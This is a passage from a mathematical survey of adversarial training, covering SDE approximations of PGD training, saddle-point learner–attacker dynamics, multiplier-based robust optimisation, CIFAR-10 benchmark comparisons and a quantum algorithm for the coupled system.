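for every batch size. This is the penalty that Gu and colleagues describe in words. It contains the square of the gradient's length, whereas a small fixed budget gives ε times the length itself. The difference comes from how far the attack travels. A fixed-budget attacker moves every input by ε, but K steps along the raw gradient move an input by Kη‖∇ₓℓ‖, which is further where the loss is steeper.

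In the two-point example the input gradients are 2θ(θ − 1) and 2θ². With Kη = 0.5 and a separate perturbation for each point, the loss plus the attack's penalty is

½[(1 − θ)² + θ²](1 + θ²).

Its minimiser is θ = 0.41. The ordinary solution is θ = 0.5 and the robust solution for an attack budget of 0.5 is θ = 0.2, so the minimiser is only about 30% of the way from the ordinary solution to the robust one. Under an attack with that budget, it has a robust risk of 0.505, slightly worse than the 0.5 achieved by ignoring the input.

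Sharing the perturbation weakens the effect further. Here m = θ(2θ − 1) and V = θ², so V/B shrinks as the batch grows, and ‖m‖² is zero at θ = 0.5. If the program draws the examples of each batch independently, the minimiser is 0.41 for B = 1, 0.45 for B = 2 and 0.49 for B = 10. As B grows further, the minimiser approaches 0.5, the solution without the attack.

The expansion assumes that Kη is small, but using it at Kη = 0.5 explains little of the gap between 0.41 and 0.2. If the attacker covers the total of 0.5 in many tiny steps, with no penalty, the attack can be solved exactly. It multiplies each error by e^(θ²), and training settles at 0.39 instead of 0.41. Most of the gap arises because the raw-gradient attack does not take the inputs to the edge of the uncertainty set. At θ = 0.41 it moves them by only 0.24 and 0.17. An attack that follows the sign of the gradient, with the same total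 of 0.5, takes both inputs to the edge, and training then settles at 0.2. The derivation above does not cover this attack, because the sign is not a smooth function of θ.

There is still a connection with robust optimisation. The perturbation Kη∇ₓℓ is exactly the one that maximises

δ·∇ₓℓ − ‖δ‖²/(2Kη),

and the maximum is (Kη/2)‖∇ₓℓ‖². To first order, then, separate perturbations do solve a robust problem, but one in which the attacker pays a quadratic price for distance instead of obeying a limit on it. The price depends on the number and size of the attack steps. It does not depend on λ, which was supposed to set it.

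In the two-point example, one can always choose Kη so that this problem and the fixed-budget problem have the same solution. A value of about 2.7 gives θ = 0.2. This kind of retuning works whenever there is a single parameter, and 2.7 is far outside the range where the expansion is accurate.

### What the approximation guarantees

Li and colleagues define how well the SDE approximates training by comparing the distributions of the parameters, and Gu and colleagues adopt their definition. Comparing individual paths would make no sense, because the randomness in training comes from the draw of mini-batches, which is unrelated to the Brownian motion in the SDE.

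Fix a time T and run the algorithm for T/η steps. The SDE is a weak approximation of order α if, for every test function φ, there is a constant C, independent of η, such that

|E φ(θₖ) − E φ(Θ at time kη)| ≤ Cη^α for all k up to T/η.

The test functions must have α + 1 continuous derivatives, and neither they nor their derivatives may grow faster than a polynomial. All polynomials qualify, so the means, variances and higher moments of the two distributions agree up to an error of order η^α. The mini-batch noise does not have to be normally distributed.

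Gu and colleagues prove that their SDE is a weak approximation of order 2. The mean and second moments of a single step match up to an error of order η³. There are T/η steps, so the accumulated error is of order η². They tested this result on a quadratic loss with ten parameters, for which the SDE has an explicit solution, using B = 20 and K = 5. They averaged 100,000 training runs at each of several step sizes and plotted the error in the expected loss against η on logarithmic axes. The slope was 2.08, close to the theoretical value of 2. The runs included the penalty λΨ with λ = 2, which the SDE omits, so they also confirm that the penalty does not matter at this order.

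The order of the approximation matters because, with K fixed, the whole effect of the attack is of order η. Even the ordinary gradient flow of f, with no attacker or noise, is a first-order weak approximation of adversarial training. Similarly, for SGD, Li and Wang (2022) point out in *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent* that any smooth positive definite noise matrix gives first-order accuracy.

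As η goes to zero with K fixed, the attack in this model shrinks along with the steps, so the SDE becomes dθ/dt = −∇f(θ), the flow of ordinary training rather than of adversarial training with a fixed budget. Restoring the hard constraint would not change this limit, because once Kη times the largest input gradient is below ε, the attack never reaches the edge of the uncertainty set and the projection has no effect.

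To keep the attack at a fixed size, K would have to grow in proportion to 1/η. The theorem does not cover this case, because its constant C depends on K. The neglected terms include one of order K²η³ per step, which adds up to order (Kη)² over a fixed time. If Kη stays constant, that contribution does not vanish as η shrinks.

An error of order η² can also be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Take a single parameter, the loss ½(θ − x)², and inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. This is the one-dimensional case of the quadratic model. Without the penalty λΨ, each attack step multiplies the gap between the batch mean and θ by 1 + η, so training multiplies θ by 1 − a at every step, where

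a = η(1 + η)^K,

and adds a times the batch mean. After many steps the variance of θ is a/(B(2 − a)). With η = 0.05, K = 5 and B = 20, this is 0.00165, compared with 0.00128 for training without an attack. In the SDE, the attack strengthens the pull towards zero but leaves the noise coefficient unchanged, and the variance comes out as 0.00098. The SDE therefore has the attack making the trained parameter steadier, when in fact it makes it less steady. Both numbers are compatible with the theorem, since η² is 0.0025.

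The pull towards zero does exist, though. Gu and colleagues calculate that in a direction of curvature c, the part of the expected loss that depends on the starting point decays at the rate 2c + (2K + 1)ηc², compared with 2c for SGD. This comparison slightly overstates the attack's effect, because the SGD rate comes from the first-order equation. The second-order rate is 2c + ηc², so the attack itself adds 2Kηc². The attack speeds up training in this model because it pushes the inputs away from θ, which lengthens the learner's next step back towards them.

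A longer step helps only up to a point, because the iteration above diverges when a exceeds 2. With curvature c and five attack steps, it diverges once ηc exceeds 0.39, while training without an attack stays stable up to ηc = 2. The SDE converges at every step size.

This defect is not specific to adversarial training. *On the Interaction of Batch Noise, Adaptivity, and Compression, under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2025) proves that three different SDEs are all valid weak approximations of the same SGD. It also notes that, on a quadratic loss, the first-order equation wrongly suggests that gradient descent converges at any learning rate. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, explain that SDE models expand in the product of step size and curvature, an expansion that breaks down when the product is of order one. Deep networks often train in that range, close to the stability limit.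 Schmid and Murray's equations track the mean and covariance of the parameters and recover the instability at curvature 2/η, but they fail where the parameters' distribution is far from normal.

In practice, SDEs are often more accurate than this suggests. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) acknowledges that they can break down at large learning rates, but cites experiments in which they closely tracked their optimisers on several types of network, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Those experiments did not include an attacker. For adversarial training, the direct test of the error rate is the one on the ten-parameter quadratic.

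### The assumptions

The approximation theorem requires the following.

- The loss is three times continuously differentiable in θ and x together, and the average loss and the average squared input gradient are finite.
- While θ stays in a bounded region, the input gradient, the mixed derivatives and the product of the two are bounded over all the data.
- The drift and the noise coefficient are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they change at most in proportion to the change in θ. They also have three derivatives of at most polynomial growth.
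- The parameter gradient, and the product of the mixed derivatives with the input gradient, grow at most linearly in ‖θ‖. The factor in this bound may depend on the example, but all its moments must be finite.

Gu and colleagues take the smoothness conditions on the drift and noise to hold for networks with sufficiently smooth activation and loss functions. The growth conditions are harder to meet. Even linear regression with squared error violates them, because in the two-point example the product of the mixed derivative and the input gradient grows like θ³. Li and colleagues describe a standard workaround for SGD. If the iterates stay within a bounded region, one can alter the loss outside it without affecting training, and the theorem then applies to the altered loss.

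Li and colleagues also warn that the constant C generally depends on the test function, the time T, the number of parameters and the Lipschitz constants, but they do not estimate how strongly. An error of Cη² may therefore be small or very large for a network with millions of parameters.

### Long runs and the invariant measure

A theorem about a fixed time T doesn't describe where training ends up. To study that, Gu and colleagues look for an invariant measure of the SDE, which is a probability distribution over parameters such that if Θ starts with this distribution, it keeps it at all later times. They prove that the SDE has exactly one invariant measure and that the distribution of Θ approaches it exponentially fast from any starting point. The proof requires two conditions in addition to Lipschitz coefficients.

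The whole drift, b, must point inwards when the parameters are large. Specifically, there must be positive numbers r and ρ such that θ·b(θ) ≤ −r‖θ‖ whenever ‖θ‖ ≥ ρ. Gu and colleagues observe that adding a squared penalty on the parameters satisfies this condition, and they regard the theorem as a mathematical justification for that common practice.

The noise must also not vanish. The formal condition is θᵀΣ(θ)θ ≥ l‖θ‖² for some positive l. Gu and colleagues describe this as uniform ellipticity, which means that the noise has at least a minimum strength in every direction. A network with more parameters than training examples cannot have noise in every direction, because the covariance of N gradients has rank at most N − 1. Li and colleagues call positive definiteness of Σ "often too strong an assumption in practice", and they smooth the coefficients of their SDE to avoid it.

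The noise vanishes where a model fits every example perfectly, because all the gradients, and therefore Σ, are zero there. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, treat the existence of such a fit as a key feature of the dynamics of least-squares SGD. When such a fit exists, the stationary distribution can be degenerate.

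The two-point example has persistent noise because its two answers conflict. The parameter gradients are 2(θ − 1) and 2θ, whose variance is 1 for every θ. With B = 1, K = 5 and η = 0.01, the long-run distribution of the SDE near the solution is centred at about 0.488, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The attack moves the centre by 0.012, about a quarter of the standard deviation. The shift is proportional to Kη and the standard deviation to √η, so smaller steps make the attack harder to detect in a single run.

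Gu and colleagues' convergence result is strictly about the SDE, although they present it as a result about adversarial training. To apply it to the algorithm, the approximation must hold for unlimited time. For SGD, *Uniform-in-Time Weak Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms via Diffusion Approximation* (2019) proves error bounds that hold for all time, under a local strong convexity assumption on the objectives. Li and Wang need strong convexity only of the expected loss, not of the loss on each random batch. With some milder conditions added, the distribution of SGD then stays within order η² of the SDE's invariant measure. For general losses, their proof covers only times up to the order of log(1/η). The SDE takes roughly that long to escape from a saddle point, which they give as a reason not to use the approximation to determine how SGD escapes.

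The losses of neural networks are not convex, so no result yet connects the invariant measure with the outcome of a long adversarial training run on a network. Even where the connection holds, the measure concentrates around points where F is low, and the two-point example shows that these can be far from the minimum of the robust risk.

### Logistic regression

Gu and colleagues checked their interpretation of the SDE on a small classification problem. They drew inputs with five features from two normal distributions, one per class, and trained a logistic regression model for 2,000 steps with B = 10 and η = 0.005. They repeated this from 50 random starting points and recorded E‖∇ₓℓ‖² throughout.

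Under SGD, the sensitivity fell and then rose during training. Adversarial training kept it lower, and more attack steps, up to K = 20, lowered it further. However, adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered data. Average test accuracy was 84% for SGD and 78% for adversarial training with K = 10.

The result agrees with the theory, but this measure of sensitivity is a weak test of robustness. In logistic regression the input gradient is (p − y)θ, where p is the predicted probability, so its squared length, (p − y)²‖θ‖², is small whenever the weights are small. A model with all its weights at zero has a sensitivity of zero, but it makes the same prediction for every input. Growing weights would explain the rise under SGD, and the lower curves may show only that the attack limits that growth. A direct test would compare accuracy under attack, which Gu and colleagues did not measure.

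An earlier version of the work, *An SDE Framework for Adversarial Training, with Convergence and Robustness Analysis* (Gu and Guo, 2021), uses the SDE to choose the learning rate. The steps of both attacker and learner are multiplied by a control variable between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the expected loss at the end of training. In general, finding this variable means solving a partial differential equation with as many dimensions as the model has parameters, which is no easier than tuning the rate by hand. For a class of linear models, Gu and Guo found an explicit rule that keeps the rate at its maximum while the loss is large compared with the noise, then lowers it as the loss falls. In their simulations, adversarial training with this rule descended more smoothly than adversarial training or SGD at a fixed rate. But the rule minimises the loss on unaltered data, so it does not take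 robustness into account.

### The robust portfolio

Gu and colleagues also apply adversarial training to a problem from robust optimisation. An investor divides money among d assets, with nonnegative weights w that sum to 1, and the yearly returns form a random vector ξ. The investor minimises the portfolio's average loss plus ρ times its conditional value-at-risk, where the loss is −w·ξ and the conditional value-at-risk is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. In the distributionally robust version, the attacker may choose any distribution of returns within Wasserstein distance ε of the observed one.

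A known duality result turns this into a problem with a separate attack on each observed return ξᵢ:

minimise, over λ ≥ 0, w and β, λε + (1/N) Σᵢ maxᵤ[h(u) − λ‖u − ξᵢ‖₁],

h(u) = −w·u + ρβ + (ρ/α) max(0, −w·u − β).

Here u is the altered return, and β is an auxiliary variable from the definition of conditional value-at-risk. The objective again penalises the attacker for distance, but the learner now also adjusts λ, and ε appears in the first term. At the exact optimum, the penalised and robust problems have the same value.

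The training algorithm for this problem runs K ascent steps of size η_I on each return separately and then updates λ, w and β. Gu and colleagues tried it on 1,000 observations from a simulated market of ten assets, using mini-batches of 100. In this market, assets with higher average returns also carried more risk. With few or small ascent steps, the algorithm put more weight on the assets with higher returns. As K or η_I increased, the portfolio approached equal weights.

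The portfolio depended mainly on the product Kη_I. A hundred steps of 0.001 gave a similar portfolio to a single step of 0.1. In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues varied K from 1 to 256 while holding the product at 0.2, 0.02 or 0.002. Over 500 simulations, the average weights depended little on K, and the weights varied less between simulations when the product was larger. They call Kη_I the effective perturbation power, in line with the formula δ ≈ Kηu.

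The exact robust solution provides a check on this. The function h has a steepest slope of 1 + ρ/α in the portfolio's loss, and it keeps that slope over arbitrarily long distances. By the result on Wasserstein balls in the previous section, the worst case is therefore the ordinary objective plus

ε(1 + ρ/α) · max wᵢ,

a penalty on the largest holding. As ε grows, the penalty dominates, and the largest holding is smallest when all the weights are equal. Robust optimisation with a large radius and adversarial training with a large Kη_I thus lead to the same portfolio.

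Between the extremes the correspondence is looser, because the attacker's problem has no finite solution for the K steps to approach. If λ is at least (1 + ρ/α) max wᵢ, the best attack is to leave the returns unchanged. If λ is any smaller, the attacker gains without limit by moving them further. A program that stops after K steps moves the returns by a finite amount proportional to Kη_I, so the step count and step size limit the attack as the radius ε does in the exact problem. Gu and colleagues did not compare their portfolios with the exact solution for a given radius, and no formula converts one into the other.

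Their theorem also does not cover this example, because h and the ℓ₁ penalty both have kinks. The penalty's kink is at zero, where its slope does not vanish, so the penalty does not drop out of the expansion as λΨ did. The experiment supports the rule that an attack's strength depends on Kη_I, but that rule follows from the first-order formula alone, so the experiment does not test the SDE.

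## Learner and attacker moving together: saddle-point dynamics

In the SDE of the previous section, the attacker starts from zero at every training step. It could instead keep its perturbation and move it a little each time the learner moves. Let f(θ, δ) be the average loss on the training data, where δ now collects one perturbation for every example. As both step sizes go to zero together, training becomes the saddle-point flow

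dθ/dt = −∇_θ f(θ, δ),

dδ/dt = ∇_δ f(θ, δ).

When a perturbation is at the edge of the uncertainty set, the flow removes any outward component of its velocity. One backward pass through a network gives both gradients, so a step takes little more computation than a step of ordinary training. But the attacker is usually not at its best response, so the learner no longer follows the gradient of the robust risk. Whether the pair still converges to the robust solution depends on the shape of f.

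### Orbits and spirals

The simplest case is f(x, y) = xy, where x is the learner's number and y the attacker's. The only saddle point is (0, 0). The flow is

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x,

and the squared distance from the saddle point changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2yx = 0. Every path is therefore a circle around the saddle point, which the pair completes in 2π units of time and then repeats. *Robust distributed linear programming* (2014) makes the general point that a saddle point is only guaranteed to be stable under this kind of flow, which means that nearby paths stay nearby but need not approach it.

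If both players take a finite step of size η from the same position, their squared distance from the saddle point grows by a factor of 1 + η² at each step, so the pair spirals outwards. If the attacker instead responds to the learner's new position, as in PGD training, the pair stays on a closed ellipse for any η below 2.

Now subtract (μ/2)y² with μ > 0, which makes f strictly concave in y. The flow becomes

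dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x − μy,

and half the squared distance now changes at the rate −μy². Eliminating y gives x″ + μx′ + x = 0, the equation of a damped spring. For μ below 2 the paths are inward spirals that shrink like e^(−μt/2). With μ = 0.5, each turn leaves about a fifth of the distance. For μ of 2 or more, the rotation disappears. Simultaneous steps converge too, but for μ below 2 they do so only if η is less than μ.

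Both variables converge in this example, even though the objective is curved only in the attacker's variable, y. Whenever y reaches zero while x is nonzero, the attacker moves y away from zero again, and the damping resumes.

### The distance to a saddle point

The same calculation works for any f that is convex in θ and concave in δ, provided a saddle point (θ*, δ*) exists. Take

V = ½‖θ − θ*‖² + ½‖δ − δ*‖²

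and differentiate it along the flow:

dV/dt = −(θ − θ*)·∇_θ f + (δ − δ*)·∇_δ f.

A convex function lies above its tangents, so the first term is at most f(θ*, δ) − f(θ, δ). A concave function lies below its tangents, so the second is at most f(θ, δ) − f(θ, δ*). Adding the two gives

dV/dt ≤ f(θ*, δ) − f(θ, δ*).

A saddle point satisfies f(θ*, δ) ≤ f(θ*, δ*) ≤ f(θ, δ*), so the right-hand side is never positive and the distance never grows. The argument still holds when δ is confined to a convex uncertainty set, because the velocity component that the flow removes at the boundary points away from δ*.

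A function like V, which never increases along a flow, is called a Lyapunov function. Cherukuri, Mallada and colleagues (2016), in *The role of convexity in saddle-point dynamics*, trace this use of the distance to early work on nonlinear programming. The method proves stability but, as the circles show, not convergence. The paper gives a weaker condition for convergence. If f is twice continuously differentiable and convex-concave everywhere, strong curvature at a saddle point, on only one player's side, is enough for the flow to converge to a saddle point from every start.

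If the curvature is at least m > 0 everywhere for both players, the inequalities above sharpen to dV/dt ≤ −2mV, and the distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−mt). *A Unified Analysis of Saddle Flow Dynamics* (2024) gives a lower bound on the rate of this exponential convergence.

Strong curvature also limits the effect of disturbances such as gradient errors. Cherukuri and colleagues prove this for problems with equality constraints, where the flow stays within a distance of the saddle point that depends on the size of the disturbance. Linear programs have no curvature, and *Robust distributed linear programming* proves that no continuous-time algorithm for general linear programs can guarantee such a bound when the disturbance comes from uncertain problem data.

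### A faster attacker, and limit cycles

Suppose the attacker moves 1/τ times as fast as the learner. In the damped example the flow becomes

dx/dt = −y, τ dy/dt = x − μy.

The rotation stops once τ is at most μ²/4, which for μ = 0.5 means an attacker at least 16 times as fast as the learner. As τ goes to zero, y stays at its best response x/μ and the learner follows dx/dt = −x/μ, the gradient flow of the worst-case loss x²/(2μ). A fast attacker therefore recovers the robust flow of the first section, and PGD training roughly approximates this by taking several attack steps per training step. If the learner is much faster instead, the order of play reverses and the attacker in effect commits first. The two orders can lead to different values unless there is a saddle point.

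When f = xy, the best response is not unique at x = 0, and making the attacker faster is not enough to produce convergence. If the attacker is restricted to |y| ≤ 1, the worst-case loss is |x|. A learner and attacker that start far from the origin move along the edge of the uncertainty set until x reaches zero, then follow the ellipse x² + τy² = τ forever, with x swinging between −√τ and √τ. Making the attacker a hundred times faster makes the swing ten times smaller.

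Without convexity or concavity, the flow can leave the robust solution even when it starts right beside it. Take

f(x, y) = xy − x²/2 + x⁴/12, with |y| ≤ 3,

which is linear in y but not convex in x when |x| < 1. The worst-case loss is 3|x| − x²/2 + x⁴/12, and its only minimum is at x = 0. At equal speeds, the flow inside the uncertainty set is

dx/dt = x − x³/3 − y, dy/dt = x,

which is the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of an electrical circuit that oscillates by itself. From every starting point except the origin, it approaches a single closed curve on which x swings between about −2 and 2. Such an attracting orbit is called a limit cycle. The circles of f = xy are different, since a small push moves the pair to another circle and it stays there.

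A faster attacker does not make the origin stable here either, but it shrinks the cycle. For small τ, the attacker reaches its limit of 3 on each swing, and x stays within roughly 3√τ of the solution.

### Multipliers in place of projection

Control theorists had used flows of this kind for robust optimisation before anyone applied them to neural networks. Ma, Vaidya and Elia (2018) applied a related method to power grids in *The Primal-Dual Gradient Method for Non-Convex Robust Optimization*. In 2019 Ebrahimi, Elia and Vaidya presented *A continuous time dynamical system approach for solving robust optimization* at the European Control Conference. All three then worked with Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019) to turn the approach into a randomised training algorithm in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*. They describe the conference paper's method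 as deterministic and not applied to deep learning.

Write ℓᵢ(θ, δᵢ) for the loss on example i under the perturbation δᵢ, and describe the uncertainty set by an inequality h(δᵢ) ≤ 0 with h convex. For the maximum norm, h(δ) = ‖δ‖∞ − ε. Esfandiari and colleagues begin by rewriting the robust problem in epigraph form, which moves the worst-case loss into a constraint by means of an extra variable s:

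minimise s over θ and s, subject to Σᵢ max over h(δᵢ) ≤ 0 of ℓᵢ(θ, δᵢ) ≤ s.

At the solution, s equals the total worst-case loss. They then attach a multiplier to each constraint, which is a nonnegative number that acts as a price for violating it. The price λ belongs to the constraint on s, and each example has its own price vᵢ for exceeding the attack budget. Together they give the Lagrangian

𝓛 = s + λ[Σᵢ(ℓᵢ(θ, δᵢ) − vᵢh(δᵢ)) − s].

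At each step the algorithm draws a random example j and makes four updates, all with step size a. The notation [·]₊ means that negative numbers are replaced by zero.

1. The learner's variables descend: θ ← θ − aλ∇_θ ℓⱼ and s ← s − a(1 − λ).
2. The first price adjusts: λ ← [λ + a(ℓⱼ − s − Σᵢ vᵢh(δᵢ))]₊.
3. Every perturbation ascends: δᵢ ← δᵢ + a(∇_δ ℓᵢ − vᵢ∇h(δᵢ)).
4. Every budget price adjusts: vᵢ ← [vᵢ + aλh(δᵢ)]₊.

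The dynamics never project δ back into the uncertainty set. A perturbation may exceed its budget for a while, but vᵢ then rises and pulls it back. Avoiding projection helps when the uncertainty set is, say, an intersection of ellipsoids, because each projection would require solving a separate optimisation problem. It helps little for the maximum norm, where projection only means clipping each pixel.

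The Lagrangian is concave in λ and in δ separately, but not jointly, because it contains their product. Postek and Shtern (2021), in *First-order algorithms for robust optimization problems via convex-concave saddle-point Lagrangian reformulation*, remove this obstacle by replacing each perturbation with its product with the multiplier. Esfandiari and colleagues keep the original variables but omit the factor λ by which true gradient ascent on 𝓛 would multiply line 3. Ebrahimi, in *Saddle Dynamics for Solving Robust Optimization and Adversarially Robust Learning Problems*, likewise presents this omission as the difference from ordinary primal-dual dynamics, since the velocity is no longer the gradient of the Lagrangian.

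The omission works because a modified distance still falls. In continuous time, give the term ‖δ − δ*‖² in V the weight λ*, the value of λ at the saddle point, and add the squared distances of s, λ and v from their own saddle values. The cross terms then cancel, and with z = (θ, s),

dV/dt ≤ 𝓛(z*, λ, δ, v*) − 𝓛(z, λ*, δ*, v) ≤ 0.

The argument uses concavity in δ alone. Ebrahimi reports that, for convex problems, the optimum is a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium of the continuous flow, so every path approaches it. The deterministic discrete algorithm converges with shrinking steps, and with constant steps it approaches a small neighbourhood of the optimum at a linear rate.

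### The convergence theorem

For the randomised algorithm, Esfandiari and colleagues assume that h is convex and that every example's loss is convex in θ and strictly concave in δ. They also assume λ* > 0, which always holds in the epigraph form because s is stationary only where λ = 1. The step size is γₖ divided by the length of the whole update vector, where the γₖ have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. By their theorem, the expected values of (θ, s) and δ then converge to the robust solution.

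As stated, the theorem claims too much about s. Once θ, δ and v are at rest and the total worst-case loss is R, the Lagrangian reduces to

𝓛 = R − (s − R)(λ − 1),

which is the example f = xy again, shifted and with the opposite sign. In continuous time, s and λ circle around (R, 1) for ever. Shrinking steps do not stop them, since the infinite sum of the γₖ lets the pair keep turning while its distance from the centre never falls. Strict convexity in the learner's variables would rule this out, but the objective s is linear. The parameters and perturbations can still settle, and they are what matters for training.

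The proof also requires the same point to satisfy the saddle inequalities for every example that the algorithm might draw. In the two-point example, the gradients at the robust solution are −0.9 on one example and 0.9 on the other, so only their average is zero. Stochastic methods with shrinking steps can often work under this weaker condition, so a different step rule and proof might avoid the requirement.

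### Accuracy and training time on CIFAR-10

The version that Esfandiari and colleagues ran on networks differs from the one in the theorem. It updates θ on every mini-batch at an ordinary learning rate and the other variables once per epoch (one pass through the data). In the main tests, they also put the projection back to make the results comparable with other methods.

The table shows their results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, close to the 8 brightness levels out of 255 used by Mądry and colleagues. Free-8 saves computation by using the gradients from the parameter updates to compute the attack as well. TRADES uses a different loss that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness, and FeatureScatter builds its perturbations from the network's internal features. Descent-ascent is the saddle-point method without multipliers.

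| Training method | Clean images | One-step attack | 20-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 35.2% | 5.9% | not reported |
| Seven-step PGD | 85.7% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 1,269 |
| Free-8 | 86.0% | 53.6% | 46.8% | 289 |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 61.1% | 56.6% | 1,006 |
| FeatureScatter | 90.0% | 78.4% | 70.5% | 3,132 |
| Descent-ascent | 82.0% | 80.4% | 44.3% | not reported |
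| Saddle-point method with projection | 82.9% | 81.2% | 45.9% | 291 |

The saddle-point method matched the accuracy of seven-step PGD training against the 20-step attack and trained in less than a quarter of the time. But Free-8 was as fast and slightly more accurate, both on clean images and against the 20-step attack. Most of the saving probably comes from taking one attack step where PGD takes seven, since the multipliers added only 1.6 percentage points to the accuracy of plain descent-ascent.

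The one-step result is weak evidence of robustness. The one-step attack lowered the network's accuracy by less than 2 points, while 20 steps lowered it by 37, so the gradient at the clean image must be a poor guide to the worst perturbation nearby. Accuracy was 46.4% against 100 steps of PGD, which suggests that the 20-step figure is not simply due to stopping the attack early.

Results on other data were mixed. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the method reached 19.0% accuracy against the 20-step attack, below seven-step PGD training (22.6%) and Free-8 (25.9%). On photographs of house numbers it reached 61.4%, above PGD training (47.9%).

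Esfandiari and colleagues also examined whether perturbations stay within budget without projection. Some exceeded the budget of 0.03 during training, but most ended below it. For one image, v fell from 1 to 0 by about epoch 180, the size of the perturbation settled at 0.026, and the perturbation stopped changing around epoch 300. This is weak evidence of a saddle point, because the step size for these variables is multiplied by e^(−0.001k) after each epoch k. By epoch 180 it is about a ten-millionth of its initial value, so the perturbation would have stopped changing almost wherever it was. The schedule also violates the theorem's condition on the step sizes, because their sum is only about 40 times the first.

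### The concavity assumption

In the two-point example the loss on a point is (θ(x + δ) − y)². Its second derivative in δ is 2θ², which is never negative, so the loss is convex in δ and the theorem does not apply. The robust risk is still convex in θ, because a maximum of functions convex in θ is also convex in θ, however those functions depend on δ.

The trouble extends to every linear model. There the loss depends on θ and δ only through the prediction θ·(x + δ). If it is convex in θ, it must be a convex function of the prediction, and it is then convex in δ as well. No such loss can be strictly concave in δ, so the theorem covers no linear model. (For deep networks, Esfandiari and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions fail.)

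The flow can still reach the robust solution when the theorem does not apply. In the two-point example with a budget of 0.5, it does so if it starts with no perturbations and θ between 0 and 1. The first input shrinks to 0.5, the second grows to 1.5, and θ then moves to the robust solution, 0.2.

The multipliers can also supply the missing concavity. If h(δ) = δ² − ε², the term −vh adds −2v to the second derivative in δ, so the loss minus vh is strictly concave in δ once v exceeds θ². At the robust solution the two multipliers are 0.36 and 0.12, both above θ² = 0.04. The Lyapunov argument therefore works near the solution, even though the algorithm's assumptions formally fail there.

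The flow can fail if one of the two points is dropped. With only (1, 1) and the same budget of 0.5, the input a = 1 + δ ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. The worst-case loss is smallest at θ = 1, where it is 0.25 and is attained at both ends of the range. No saddle point exists, because the learner's best reply to any fixed input is a perfect fit, and the attacker can then raise the loss by changing the input. With best play, the loss is therefore zero if the attacker commits first and 0.25 if the learner does.

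The saddle-point flow is

dθ/dt = −2(θa − 1)a, da/dt = 2(θa − 1)θ.

When training starts at θ = 0 and a = 1, the prediction is too low, so the attacker shrinks the input to 0.5 and holds it there. The learner then fits that input, and θ approaches 2. The training loss goes to zero, but at θ = 2 an input of 1.5 produces a prediction of 3, so the true robust risk is 4, compared with 1 for a model that ignores its input.

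Speeding up the attacker does not help. When θ is between 1 and 2, the best attack is at the upper end of the range, but an input of 0.5 is still a local maximum, so an attacker that climbs the gradient from its old position stays there. Random restarts, as in PGD training, help because an attack that starts at a uniformly random input and climbs to an end of the range reaches the upper end more often as θ grows. For small learning steps, θ then settles around 0.88, where the robust risk is 0.31, not far from the optimum.

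A saddle point does exist if the attacker may randomise. In this case, the attacker chooses 0.5 with probability 3/4 and 1.5 with probability 1/4, and the learner's best reply is θ = 1.

### A quantum algorithm for the coupled system

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Robust Training*, also treat attacker and learner as one dynamical system, but in discrete time. The state is the pair (δ, θ), and each update is a single PGD attack step followed by a training step at the new δ. They aim to compute the state after a fixed number T of updates without running the attacks one after another.

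The first step is to replace the attack's sign and clipping operations, and both gradients, with polynomials, so that the whole update is a polynomial in the state. Carleman lifting then treats every product of state coordinates, up to some degree N, as a separate variable. The update is linear in these variables, apart from the error from ignoring products of higher degree. Stacking all T updates gives one large, sparse system of linear equations. A quantum linear solver can encode the solution in a quantum state, using a number of queries that grows at most about linearly in T and polylogarithmically in the number of lifted variables.

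The main theorem concerns the polynomial system and holds only in a restricted region:

- The matrix of every lifted update must have a norm of at most some ρ < 1, so that each update is a contraction.
- The joint state (δ, θ) must keep a Euclidean norm below 1 throughout.
- The matrices must be sparse, and the quantum computer must be able to load the data and query the matrices efficiently.
- The final parameters must make up a non-negligible share of the encoded solution, and they must be sparse enough to read out.

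Wang and colleagues need further conditions to extend the result to actual PGD updates. Every coordinate of the scaled input gradient must stay a minimum distance from zero, where the sign function jumps. Before clipping, every coordinate of the perturbation must stay away from the edge of the budget, on one side or the other, because the clipping function has a kink there. The polynomials must also approximate the gradients closely, and the learner's gradient may change at most in proportion to the perturbation.

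Contraction is a severe requirement. Even the flow for f = xy violates it, since simultaneous steps push the pair outwards. PGD updates would contract in this way only if every pixel's perturbation ended each update at the edge of the budget, because two nearby values that are not clipped move by the same amount and stay the same distance apart. The loss would also have to curve upwards in every direction of parameter space, which rules out the flat directions common in networks with more parameters than data. Wang and colleagues describe their setting as a local stable regime and suggest measuring the state as a deviation from a reference point. This makes the norm condition easier to meet but does not remove flat directions.

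Their numerical test used the handwritten digits 0 to 4, with 144 input features and a classifier of 60 parameters. They solved the linear system with a software implementation of a standard quantum algorithm. Accuracy on clean and attacked images levelled off after a short transient and stayed stable over 120,000 steps. The test illustrates how the reduced model behaves but does not measure a speed-up over ordinary adversarial training.

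## The attack as a flow, for single inputs and for distributions

The saddle-point flow moves each perturbation along the raw gradient of the loss, but the standard PGD attack uses only the gradient's sign. To find the continuous-time counterpart of that attack, we fix the model and the answer, let only the input x move, and write L(x) for the model's loss on x.

### Steepest ascent under the maximum norm

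Suppose the attacker may take a small step αv, where every entry of v lies between −1 and 1. As in the section on regularisation, the best v is the sign of the gradient, because each coordinate contributes separately to the linearised increase in the loss, αv·∇L(x). If v is instead limited to Euclidean length 1, the best v is the normalised gradient, ∇L/‖∇L‖₂. Both attackers take a full step however flat the loss is, unlike the attacker in the SDE model, which uses the raw gradient.

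Where the derivative in coordinate i is zero, every vᵢ from −1 to 1 is equally good. The continuous version of the attack is therefore a differential inclusion, which specifies a set of allowed velocities at each point:

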